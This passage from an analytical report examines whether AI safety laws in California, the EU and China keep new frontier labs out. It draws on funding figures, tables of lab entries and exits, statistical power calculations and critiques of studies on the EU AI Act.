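| Before the test | $5 billion | 10 |
| With the test and the downturn | $3 billion | 5 |
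| With the downturn but no test (the counterfactual) | $4 billion | 8 |
| Another region with equally low funding and no test | $3 billion | 6 |

The test stopped three labs in the region, the difference between eight and five. A researcher who compares the two years without accounting for funding will attribute five lost labs to the test, including two that the downturn stopped. A researcher who controls for funding by comparing the region with the other region that had $3 billion will attribute only one. That comparison excludes the effect of the market trend, but it also leaves out the two labs that never started because investors feared the test.

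The total effect is the direct effect plus the effect through funding:

−1 + (−1 × 2) = −3

Here −1 is the lab that compliance costs stopped, and −1 × 2 is the withheld $1 billion multiplied by two labs per billion. A researcher must choose between estimating the total effect and estimating the direct effect at a given level of funding. Testing the entrenchment claim requires the total effect, because a lab is kept out whether a rule stops it from raising money or requires an auditor it can't afford. The direct effect still helps a legislator choose a remedy. In this example, simpler paperwork would save at most one lab, while reassuring investors might save two.

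To estimate the total effect, the researcher should control for market conditions that the test can't change, such as interest rates, or for funding before anyone expected the test. A comparison region helps if it had the same downturn, but not if the withheld money goes there. If the region with the test loses three labs and the money funds two extra labs in the comparison region, the net loss is one. A local legislator will care about all three lost labs, but an incumbent selling worldwide has only one fewer competitor.

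Even the direct effect is harder to find than it looks in the table. Once investors become cautious, they may back only the most impressive founders. Their region's $3 billion would then go to better teams than the other region's $3 billion, and the success of those teams would hide some of the harm from compliance costs.

Funding data also leave the effect of regulation on capital unclear. Venture capital investment set a record in the first quarter of 2026, SB 53's first three months in force. This rules out a general collapse, but the total might have been higher without the law, and three incumbents received more than half of it. In Europe, the shortage of capital largely predates the rules. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) reports that between 2020 and 2025, AI received 34% of the €1.33 trillion in venture capital invested in the United States and 18% of the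 €252 billion invested in Europe. That is about €452 billion against €45 billion. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they can explain little of this tenfold gap unless investors reacted years in advance.

### Could clear rules bring investors in?

Safety rules might also ease entry by ending uncertainty. Suppose an investor expects a new lab to earn $60 million before any cost of regulation. A bill that would cost the lab $200 million has an even chance of passing. Investing now has an expected value of

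$60 million − 0.5 × $200 million = −$40 million

so the investor waits and funds the lab only if the bill fails. If legislators instead pass a clear rule that costs $50 million, the investor can expect a $10 million gain and has no reason to wait. A believable promise never to regulate would be better still, at $60 million. The argument for legal certainty therefore works best where some regulation is likely anyway. It does not show that a rule attracts more entrants than its permanent absence would.

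Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen find that regulatory uncertainty deters investment more consistently than regulation itself does, especially among smaller firms. They cite a study which found that the extra delay for the first medical device of its kind shrank when regulators issued objective guidance. Much of their evidence comes from outside AI, and some of it concerns uncertainty about monetary policy, so it is better evidence that uncertainty deters investment than of how large the effect is. They also cite studies that found lower venture funding after European privacy law took effect.

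Regulation may also reassure customers. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report that some researchers have linked privacy regulation to small gains in consumer trust. An unknown lab has more to gain from this than a well-known incumbent, but the American laws offer it little help. Heron's one-page transparency report is unlikely to persuade a cautious bank. The exemption saves Heron the cost of a safety framework, but it also means Heron can't point to a legal duty to follow one, although it could publish a framework voluntarily.

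Efforts to remove rules can also create uncertainty. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen warn that the order may disrupt innovation. An investor in 2026 had to consider both what SB 53 required and whether it would survive. If funding for new labs fell that year, some of the drop might be due to the fight over the law rather than its requirements.

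## What do the dates of entries and exits show?

Most serious attempts to reach the frontier leave a public record: a founding date, a large funding round and sometimes a model or an announcement that the developer is quitting. These records help identify who is trying, which funding totals don't. If safety rules keep new developers out, fewer might start, or more might quit, after the rules are introduced.

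### Who counts as an entrant?

The number of entrants depends on the definition. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 research-led AI startups, many of which the venture capital firm backs. Labs pursuing general intelligence account for only $15 billion of the $40 billion these startups have raised. A narrower definition is better for a question about frontier developers. It counts a lab that started in 2023 or later, trains or plans to train its own models as a route to general-purpose AI, and has closed a single funding round of at least $1 billion. The $1 billion threshold is about what Heron would spend on R&D compute by the lower of the earlier estimates.

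Eleven labs qualify as of early December 2026. Many of the details come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a study of six of them by the forecasting company FutureSearch. In the study, a released model is frontier-level if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index.

| Lab | Home country | Founding | First round of $1 billion or more | First frontier-level model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
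| xAI | United States | March 2023 | May 2024 ($6 billion) | Grok 3, February 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | China | March 2023 | February 2024 (about $1 billion) | Arguably Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 |
| Mistral | France | April 2023 | September 2025 (€1.7 billion) | None clearly |
| DeepSeek | China | July 2023 | May 2026 (about $7 billion) | R1, January 2025 |
| Reflection AI | United States | March 2024 | October 2025 ($2 billion) | None |
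| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | United States and Israel | June 2024 | September 2024 ($1 billion) | None released |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | February 2025 | July 2025 ($2 billion) | None |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) | France | Late 2025 | March 2026 ($1.03 billion) | None |
| Ineffable Intelligence | United Kingdom | Late 2025 | 2026 ($1.1 billion) | None |
| Mirendil | United States | June 2026 (launch) | November 2026 ($1 billion) | None |
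| Discovery Loop | United States | August 2026 | December 2026 ($1.2 billion) | None |

The last two, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, are doubtful cases. Mirendil, whose two founders left Anthropic, plans to sell AI that improves AI (Dina (2026), *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas (2026)) places it among the best-funded new entrants in frontier research. Jeff Dean, long one of Google's leading researchers, announced Discovery Loop's funding on its website (Dean (2026), *Our Seed Round*). FutureSearch expects the company to use other developers' frontier models more than it trains its own.

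The funding condition excludes Noeri, a lab that two Stanford professors launched with $110 million (Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*), and Emulate, which was in talks to raise up to $700 million in September (Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Funding can also be a poor guide to which developers are at the frontier. DeepSeek relied on its founder's hedge fund until May 2026, so applying the condition that April would have excluded it, even though it had reached the frontier fifteen months earlier.

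xAI and DeepSeek each took less than two years to reach the frontier. SSI has had two and a half years and Reflection nearly three, although Reflection started out building coding agents. SSI has released no models, papers or products, as FutureSearch notes. Thinking Machines' first foundation model, Inkling, ranked thirteenth of about a hundred when it came out. Reflection's first open-weight model scored 30 on the same index in October 2026, when fifth place required 54.

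The later labs seem to be having a harder time. Safety rules are an unlikely reason, because none of these three labs is likely to have the $500 million in revenue that triggers the heavier American duties. Their European duties could matter more, but those don't prevent a lab from training a model and scoring it on an index. FutureSearch attributes the new labs' difficulty to their having a tiny fraction of the compute, capital and talent of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its median forecast for SSI's first frontier model is April 2031, but the range, from November 2027 to July 2039, is too wide for that date to be of much use.

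### Why did three labs leave in 2024?

Three well-known developers stopped competing to build frontier models within five months of each other. The first was Inflection AI, founded in March 2022. Microsoft announced the hiring of Inflection's team on 19 March 2024. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) presented the change as a chance to sell customised models to businesses.

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, had access to the companies' internal documents and described a weaker business. According to its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was broadly as capable as many competitors, but the company hadn't been able to increase or sustain its number of users. Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI’s 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025) reports that two of Inflection's founders were already discussing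 the company's uncertain future in autumn 2023.

Adept, which was building AI agents for office work, raised $350 million in March 2023. Amazon hired its chief executive and other founders on 28 June 2024, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reported. Adept said its original plan would have required "significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", according to GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*.

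Character.AI followed on 2 August. The chatbot company said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2024), that many more pre-trained models had become available since it began, so it would make greater use of other developers' models. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, later told the Financial Times that it had become "insanely expensive to train frontier models" and extremely difficult to finance, according to Durán's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*. The two reasons are compatible, but Character.AI had also lost its founders and a fifth of its staff in the deal with Google.

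None of the three companies blamed safety rules in these statements. The EU's duties for general-purpose models would not take effect for at least another year, and California's would take effect later still. President Biden's executive order required some reports in 2024, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about ten times what Inflection said it had used to train Inflection-2.

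The dates do not rule out an anticipation effect, in which companies leave because they expect regulation. When each of the three left, the EU had already agreed on the AI Act, in December 2023, and California's legislature was considering SB 1047. Character.AI's announcement came one day after the AI Act entered into force. But Inflection's troubles began before SB 1047 existed, and fear of regulation does not explain why Pi had trouble keeping its users.

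### Do the entries follow the rules?

The next table lists the entries and exits alongside the main legal events. The list of exits is probably incomplete, because a lab can stop training large models without announcing it. xAI's 2026 merger with SpaceX is not listed as an exit because the merged company still develops Grok.

| Period | Main legal events | Entries | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2023 | Biden's executive order | xAI, Moonshot, Mistral, DeepSeek | – |
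| December 2023 to July 2025 | EU AI Act agreed and signed; SB 1047 vetoed; SB 53 introduced | Reflection, SSI, Thinking Machines | Inflection, Adept, Character.AI |
| August to December 2025 | EU duties start; California and New York laws signed | AMI Labs, Ineffable | – |
| January to November 2026 | Californian and South Korean duties start; Illinois law signed | Mirendil, Discovery Loop | – |

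A researcher could use this record to support almost any conclusion by choosing the date that divides "before" from "after":

| Dividing date | Entries before | Entries after | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU agreement, December 2023 | 4 in 11 months | 7 in 36 months | −47% |
| EU duties start, August 2025 | 7 in 31 months | 4 in 16 months | +11% |
| California's duties start, January 2026 | 9 in 36 months | 2 in 11 months | −27% |

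The largest fall follows the EU agreement, but the four labs from 2023 all started within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which had just shown many people what was possible. The difference could also be due to chance, because even if the true rate never changed, there would be about a one-in-four probability that at least four of the eleven labs started in those first 11 months.

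The fall after January 2026 has a different problem, which is that labs are listed only once they have raised $1 billion in a single round. Only five of the nine labs from 2023 to 2025 did so within a year of starting. If the labs of 2026 follow the same pattern, the two listed so far would imply three or four in total, and there would be no fall. However, those two, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, might not count as entrants, which would leave none in 2026.

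The dates support only the limited claim that the rules in force have not stopped every serious attempt at entry, and that investors will still put $1 billion into a Californian lab that is a few months old. Incumbents help fund some of these attempts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Discovery Loop, and Google invested in Mirendil.

### How long would a reliable test take?

Suppose four serious entrants a year is normal and a rule cuts the number by a quarter, to three. After one year, a researcher tests whether the number of entrants is unusually low. If labs start independently of one another, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k entrants when the average is λ is

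e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

A fall in entry is statistically significant at the 5% level only if a count that low would occur no more than 5% of the time without the rule. With an average of four entrants a year, the chance of none is e^(−4), or 1.8%, and the chance of at most one is 9.2%, so only a year with no entrants counts as evidence of a fall. If the rule has cut the average to three, the chance of such a year is e^(−3), or 5%, so the test would miss the effect 95% of the time.

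The list has nine entrants from 2023 to 2025, or three a year. At that rate, a year with no entrants would have a 4.98% chance without the rule, just under the 5% threshold for evidence of a fall. If the rule cut the average to 2.25, the chance of a year with no entrants, and so of detecting the fall, would be e^(−2.25), or about 11%. If the normal rate were 2.9 a year instead of 3, a year with no entrants would have a 5.5% chance without the rule, and no result could count as evidence of a fall.

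More years help, but slowly. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. The number of entrants they would have to expect without the rule is roughly

[(1.645 + 0.842 × √0.75) ÷ 0.25]² ≈ 90

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard values for a 5% test and an 80% chance of detection, 0.25 is the size of the cut, and 0.75 is the share that remains. At three entrants a year, it would take 30 years to reach 90 entrants.

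| Normal number of entrants a year | Chance of detecting a 25% fall after one year | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the example) | 5% | 23 |
| 3 (the list, 2023 to 2025) | 11% | 30 |
| 23.7 (a broad count of AI labs) | 31% | 4 |

The last row uses Keenable's *90 new AI labs in five years* (2026), which used an automated web search to find 24 labs founded in 2023, 25 in 2024 and 22 in 2025. The broader count makes the test more powerful, but it is less relevant because most of these labs work on things like robots, voices or proteins, and frontier rules hardly affect them. Keenable also lists the Chinese developer 01.AI twice, once under its Chinese name, and gives Cohere's founding year as 2022 instead of 2019.

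By 2 September, Keenable had found only eight labs founded in 2026, a rate of 12 a year, which is 45% below 2025. This drop is weak evidence that California's law reduced entry. Keenable warns that very young labs often have little documentation, and its list omits Discovery Loop, which had started the month before. Its companion study of funding, *27 AI labs founded since 2021 raised about $54.66B* (2026), is even less reliable, because it includes Anthropic, which alone has raised more than twice that total.

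A larger effect would be easier to detect. At three entrants a year, a researcher would need about seven years to have the same 80% chance of detecting a rule that halved entry. They would detect a rule that stopped all entry in the first year, provided they could see new labs as soon as they started.

These calculations also assume that the researcher knows the normal rate exactly, but nine labs in three years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.4 to 5.7 a year. Waiting doesn't fully solve the problem, because it adds no data from before the rules. Even with unlimited data from after the rules, a standard test against those three years would detect a one-quarter fall in the rate only about 20% of the time. The real chance is probably lower still, since labs tend to start in waves, as they did after ChatGPT.

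### The labs that nobody started

A list of labs that started despite the rules can't include any that the rules prevented. This matters because the missing labs probably differ from those on the list, most of whose founders are famous and far from being marginal entrants. Discovery Loop, for example, had thousands of job applications within 24 hours of its launch, according to Dean, and its investors include the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Jennifer Doudna.

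Suppose eight groups want to start a frontier lab each year. Four have famous founders and raise $1 billion easily. The other four are less well known, and two of them could raise just enough to reach $1 billion in a normal year. If a new rule makes investors slightly more cautious and those two can't raise the money, the number of new labs falls from six to four. But if the less well-known groups would have raised only $300 million each, a list with a $1 billion minimum would leave them out and show four new labs both before and after the rule.

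A lower minimum would include more of these labs, but not those that never raised any money. Some unfunded labs may leave indirect traces, such as a rejected pitch, a company registered and then closed, or a team that planned to train a frontier model but built a product on someone else's. Investors hold much of this information and have little reason to publish it. Even a complete set of rejected pitches would need careful reading, because investors reject most startups for ordinary reasons.

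### What do founders and investors blame?

People who start or fund AI labs mostly cite money and chips as the barriers to entry. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) lists compute, data and tolerance for prolonged losses as the conditions that favour incumbents. Radical Ventures says the real constraint has shifted from capital to several years of guaranteed access to compute.

Compute and capital barriers are hard to separate in practice. Reflection rents computing capacity for $150 million a month, according to FutureSearch, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. The $4.6 billion it has raised would cover about 31 months of rent if it had no other expenses. A longer, more secure lease would require more capital.

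Radical has an interest in this story, because it co-led Discovery Loop's funding round with Khosla Ventures and wants other founders to contact it. Its list of risks is more revealing. It warns investors about cheap open-weight models, the cost of each new round of compute, incumbents that leap ahead, a lack of buyers and revenue too small to justify high valuations. It doesn't mention safety laws, and the only regulatory risk it lists is scrutiny of deals in which a large company hires a startup's team.

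Dean seems less worried about compute than his lead investor, and says that Discovery Loop already runs experiments on a scale comparable to that of much larger organisations. But he was also recruiting, which gave him a reason to play down any shortage, since few researchers would join a lab that complained about its lack of chips. DeepSeek's Liang did complain about a lack of chips, but he could blame an export ban, which did not reflect badly on his researchers.

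In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the AI search company Perplexity, names training costs in the billions and scarce compute as obstacles. He also objects that a few companies are deciding "in the name of safety" who can work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen its models' answers for users who seemed to be training competing AI. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism. The policy was a private company's restriction, not a legal requirement, so a survey that counted every complaint about "safety" as a complaint about regulation would misclassify his objection.

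Statements like these deserve more weight when the speaker risks something by making them or has to answer to a regulator, so the CMA's account of Inflection is better evidence than Inflection's own announcement. Perella's remark about costs falls in between. It was an admission of defeat, but high costs are also a more comfortable explanation than the founders' departure for Google. The companies' silence about regulation is weaker evidence still, since a startup looking for a buyer has little to gain from discussing its legal worries.

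Investors' funding decisions are harder to fake than their statements. Andreessen Horowitz called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups, but in June 2026 it co-led Mirendil's first funding round, of $200 million, as Rojas reports. Mirendil is in San Francisco, and California's law had been in force for almost six months. Andreessen Horowitz evidently didn't think the law made Mirendil a bad investment, although it might have paid more for its stake or backed a second lab without the law.

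## What do differences between countries show?

Countries have regulated AI at different times and in very different ways, so researchers can also compare them to look for an effect of regulation. If strict rules keep developers out, the strictest countries should have the fewest developers near the frontier, all else being equal.

The table compares the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2025. The model counts come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable models. The investment figures come from the same annual report, as summarised in Whittaker's *AI and the Economy*.

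| | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for new general-purpose models | No frontier law in force until January 2026 | Official tests before public release, since August 2023 | Documentation, and evaluations for the largest models, since August 2025 | No dedicated AI law |
| Private investment in AI | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | – | $5.9 billion |
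| Notable models | 50 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Companies among the 20 developers that the report lists | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

China had the tightest control over releases and about a twenty-third of America's private investment, yet it had more companies on the list. Britain had no AI law and produced one notable model. France also produced one, which was the EU's only notable model.

The report counts DeepMind, which is based in London, under Google. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* points out that the Chinese total leaves out money from state investment funds, which makes it harder to compare with the United States. The EU as a whole puts more private money into AI than China does, according to Science|Business' *State of AI 2025*, so private capital doesn't explain the ranking either.

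Four cases are too few to separate the causes anyway. Suppose a researcher explains the number of developers with the formula

developers = a + b × rules + c × capital + d × compute

This has four unknowns, a to d, and four places to fit them to. Unless two of the causes vary together across places, some set of values will fit perfectly, even if the researcher replaces the true numbers of developers with random ones. Looking at how the rules work in each place is more useful.

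### China tests models before release

China issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion must assess its safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, describes the procedure based on conversations with lawyers who handle such filings. The company submits its own test results and gives officials accounts through which they can question the model before launch. If the officials don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times.

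Scholars disagree about whether this registration is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan thinks officials turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, because officials can keep a model offline. A company can't formally fail, but it can spend a long time repeating the process.

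The tests mostly concern content. The national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks. Eight are mainly about politics and public order, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other fourteen include copyright infringement, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

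A developer must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of those risks. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive topic. The standard also calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which the developer updates every week.

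None of the 31 risks is about biological weapons or a model escaping human control. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* (Bit Wise) explains that an earlier technical document had told developers to pay attention to such dangers, but the draft of the standard dropped the reference. Although this means China's system is not a frontier safety rule in the Californian sense, it is still useful evidence about entry, because a wait for approval holds a startup back just as much whatever officials are testing for.

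An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the tests took months, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. By February 2026, officials in Beijing said they had cut the average filing time to two months, as GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported. For a lab that spends $1 billion a year and has nothing else to sell, two months would cost up to $167 million. Chinese developers can avoid some of this cost because, according to Bit Wise, the hurdles are lower for products sold to businesses and a company may launch abroad while it waits.

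### Many services, and several developers

The number of filed services has grown quickly. The first three figures below come from Cui (2025) in China Daily, and the fourth comes from Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The end-of-2025 figure comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest comes from a notice by the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

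| Date | Services filed so far |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| March 2025 | 346 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

A further 955 applications had completed a separate local registration by October 2026. These applications use a model that another company has already filed.

China's registry is open to new services. The regulator accepted 133 in September and October 2026, whereas the American list of approved credit-rating firms did not grow in 25 years. But most of the 1,245 services in the registry have little to do with frontier AI, and one company can file several. The regulator also publishes only the services it accepts, so outsiders don't know how many companies gave up.

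The evidence on developers is better. China's system of testing models before release has not left the market to one or two incumbents. Stanford HAI's list includes eight Chinese companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Ant Group and Baidu. Several are young companies competing with much larger ones. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*.

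The newcomers DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI also helped draft the national standard, alongside Alibaba and Baidu. Moonshot and Z.ai compete even though they were not among the drafters.

Another possible explanation for China's many developers is the lack of competition from OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't offer their models in mainland China. Restrictions that keep the world's leading companies out of a country can make entry easier for local ones. If that happened in China, its experience is weak evidence of what a similar test would do in California, where startups compete with the incumbents directly.

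The dates are also consistent with an entrenchment effect. The only two Chinese labs among the eleven entrants listed earlier, Moonshot and DeepSeek, both started before the rules took effect in August 2023. Registration may be part of the reason, but American chip controls and a shortage of private capital would have the same effect, especially on a list that requires a $1 billion funding round. China is a counterexample to the claim that approval before release always leaves a few incumbents in control, but its experience doesn't show how many more labs there would have been without the tests.

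### Mistral and the missing European labs

Mistral, based in Paris, is the EU's best-known attempt at a frontier developer. Science|Business calls it a competitive alternative to the American and Chinese leaders, although none of its models has clearly reached the frontier by FutureSearch's test. According to Vestbee, Mistral's founders are among those who have warned that the AI Act could stifle competitiveness and drive talent abroad.

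Mistral's funding shows little sign that the EU AI Act deterred investors. The company raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, though investors might have paid more without the Act.

The amount, about $2 billion, was still small by American standards. Anthropic raised more than thirty times as much in a single round eight months later. The European Commission found that EU investors provide most of the money for the EU's AI startups in rounds under €10 million, but their participation falls to 26% in deals above €25 million. Most late-stage money comes from the US and Britain. A European lab therefore has to look abroad when it needs enough money to train a large model.

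European companies have also been reluctant to invest in AI startups. They supply 25% of the venture capital invested in the EU but only 15% of the part that goes to AI. The chip-equipment maker ASML, which led Mistral's 2025 round, is an exception.

Britain can be used to test whether the AI Act is the main obstacle to entry in Europe, because it is outside the EU and has a similar economy to France's. If the Act were the main obstacle, Britain should have more entrants than France. But of the eleven entrants, one is British, Ineffable Intelligence, and two are French, Mistral and AMI Labs. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect. Britain also lost its most promising independent lab for a reason unrelated to safety rules, when Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

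### Did the AI Act's announcement reduce startups?

The most direct statistical evidence for a European loss comes from a 2025 thesis at the Politecnico di Milano. It used data from the business database Crunchbase on more than 55,000 AI startups founded between 2005 and 2023. A difference-in-differences analysis compared the EU, as the regulated group, with the United States before and after April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

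After that date, the number of new AI startups in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States. The result held up in several further checks, including one that added the rest of the world and one that accounted for the GDPR, which appeared to have only a slight and temporary effect. The thesis concludes that uncertainty and expected compliance costs can temporarily discourage founders. It recommends predictable rules, early communication and "sandboxes" in which startups can test products under supervision.

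The sample is large, and the question is close to the one about entrenchment. But the data end in 2023, and no duty under the AI Act applied to anyone before 2025, so any effect must have come from anticipation of the Act. Founders may have anticipated it, but those who wanted to train general-purpose models had little to fear from the 2021 proposal, which did not yet have a chapter on such models.

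The thesis also counts every kind of AI startup. A company whose software screens job applicants had more reason to worry about the proposal than a frontier lab did. Hardly any of the 55,000 startups could have been planning to train a frontier model, so a large fall in the total might not include any frontier labs.

Another difficulty is what was happening in the United States. Some made-up numbers show why it matters:

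| | Startups before | Startups after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| United States | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| EU change minus US change | | | −50 |

The method reports a loss of 50 European startups, although the EU has only ten fewer than before. The other 40 are American growth. This is correct if the EU would also have gained 40 startups without the announcement. More generally, if it would have gained x, the true effect is

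−10 − x

The announcement prevented ten European startups if foundings would otherwise have stayed level (x = 0), and none if they would have fallen by ten anyway.

There is good reason to doubt that the two regions would have grown alike. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so generative AI was booming for the last thirteen months of the data. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found that American startup formation rose by 20% in the industries most exposed to generative AI, compared with less exposed ones. The effect was significant from the first quarter of 2023. This shows that the comparison group had a large shock of its own during the period, but not whether Europe's boom was smaller, because the study compares industries within one country.

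The boom also wasn't limited to the United States. Bena and colleagues cite a study that found more small companies registering in parts of China with AI expertise. The thesis depends on how much more the boom helped the United States than Europe, but American founders had more venture capital to take advantage of it, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up Europe's energy prices in 2022.

The result can also depend on whether a study compares numbers of startups or percentage changes. Suppose foundings rise from 50 to 60 in the EU and from 200 to 240 in the United States. Both have grown by 20%, but subtracting the US increase of 40 from the EU increase of 10 gives an apparent European loss of 30 startups.

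A researcher could stop the data in November 2022, because a fall that had appeared by then could not be due to ChatGPT. A researcher could also check whether the fall was larger for the kinds of software that the proposal would have regulated most heavily. If startups making video games with AI declined as much as those making software to screen job applicants, the AI Act would be an unlikely cause.

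### Other studies of European rules

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, looked for a similar effect in healthcare. They compared the periods before and after the Act's announcement, using six years of data on approvals of AI medical devices and on patent filings. They also looked at venture funding for young European companies in the field. They found no sustained, statistically significant change in any source except the OECD's data, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed.

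That exception is weak evidence of harm, because a difference between two averages may have existed long before the announcement. But the lack of change elsewhere doesn't prove that the Act had no effect. Medical devices take years to develop, so many approvals in the later period must have come from projects that began before the proposal was published. Device makers are also used to regulation, so new rules may deter them less than they would a software startup.

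*AI in Business* (Ion, 2025), a master's thesis that compares France with Britain, reports a much larger effect. It estimates that the share of businesses using AI is 35 percentage points lower where an AI law exists. This is hard to believe because most of the AI Act's duties had not begun when Ion wrote. With only one country in each group, the estimate would also include the effects of anything else that happened in France or Britain at the time. Ion advises caution about the result. The thesis also covers companies that use AI, which are customers of frontier developers rather than their competitors.

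Surveys have problems too. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a 2025 survey by The App Association, a trade group, in which nearly 60% of small European technology companies said that regulations had delayed their product development. But 44% of small American companies also reported delays, only about 16 percentage points fewer, although the US has no comparable federal AI law. A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features, but many of these changes involved data handling, which was regulated long before the AI Act.

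The App Association blames a "regulate first, innovate later" approach in both the EU and Britain for slow access to frontier models. Britain had no AI law, so other rules must account for at least part of the complaint.

### Late launches and Italy's ban

Several well-known AI products reached Europe late. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. Meta postponed its AI assistant in June 2024 at the same regulator's request and launched it in the EU in March 2025. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Privacy and competition law delayed these products, and the companies that lost sales were incumbents. When an American product launches late, a European company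 like Mistral has a little more time to sell to its home customers without that competition.

A late launch also need not slow research. Anthropic, then a young company, offered its Claude chatbot to the public in the United States and Britain in July 2023, but not in the EU until May 2024. In March 2024, before the EU launch, it released Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models in the world at the time.

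Italy went beyond delay on 31 March 2023, when its data protection authority announced an order that stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The ban was sudden and affected one country, so it made a good natural experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses data on more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block increased, which probably explains the quick recovery.

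Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked at share prices instead in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. Shares of Italian companies with more to gain from generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of companies with less to gain. Both studies measure what happened to ChatGPT's users, so neither shows that Italy's ban made it harder to build a competing model. In principle, the ban could have made that easier by removing the market leader.

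A barrier to selling in one country can still become a barrier to entry if a startup was counting on that country's customers. Take the earlier startup that had to spend $1.19 billion for a 10% chance at a business worth $12 billion. If Europe accounts for 15% of that value and the startup cannot sell there, the business is worth $10.2 billion, and the expected gain becomes

0.10 × $10.2 billion − $1.19 billion = −$170 million

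The startup would no longer go ahead. A startup with a 20% chance of success would still expect to gain $850 million, so losing the European market would cost it money but wouldn't stop it from entering.

### The laws follow the sale

The AI Act applies based on where a system is sold, not where its developer is headquartered, which weakens all comparisons between European and American developers. China's registration works in a similar way, and Apple's AI service has completed a filing there, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

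Suppose Heron is in Texas and an identical company is in Lyon. Both sell their models in the EU, so they have the same duties under the AI Act wherever they are based. If Heron does better, the reason may be American venture capital, cheaper electricity or a larger pool of experienced researchers, but it can't be that Heron escaped the AI Act. A comparison by headquarters therefore doesn't measure the effect of the Act, which is what the researcher wants to know, though it picks up nearly every other difference between France and the United States.

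The earlier formula for misclassified developers, (1 − p − q) × τ, leads to the same conclusion. If every European and American developer sells in the EU, the law covers everyone in the supposedly unregulated group. Then p is 0 and q is 1, so the result is zero however large the true effect, τ, is.

In practice, the twin in Lyon may depend more on European customers. Suppose it expects 60% of its sales to come from the EU and Heron expects 20%. If the law's effect is proportional to that share, and τ is now the effect on a developer that sells only in Europe, the difference between them is

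(0.6 − 0.2) × τ = 0.4 × τ

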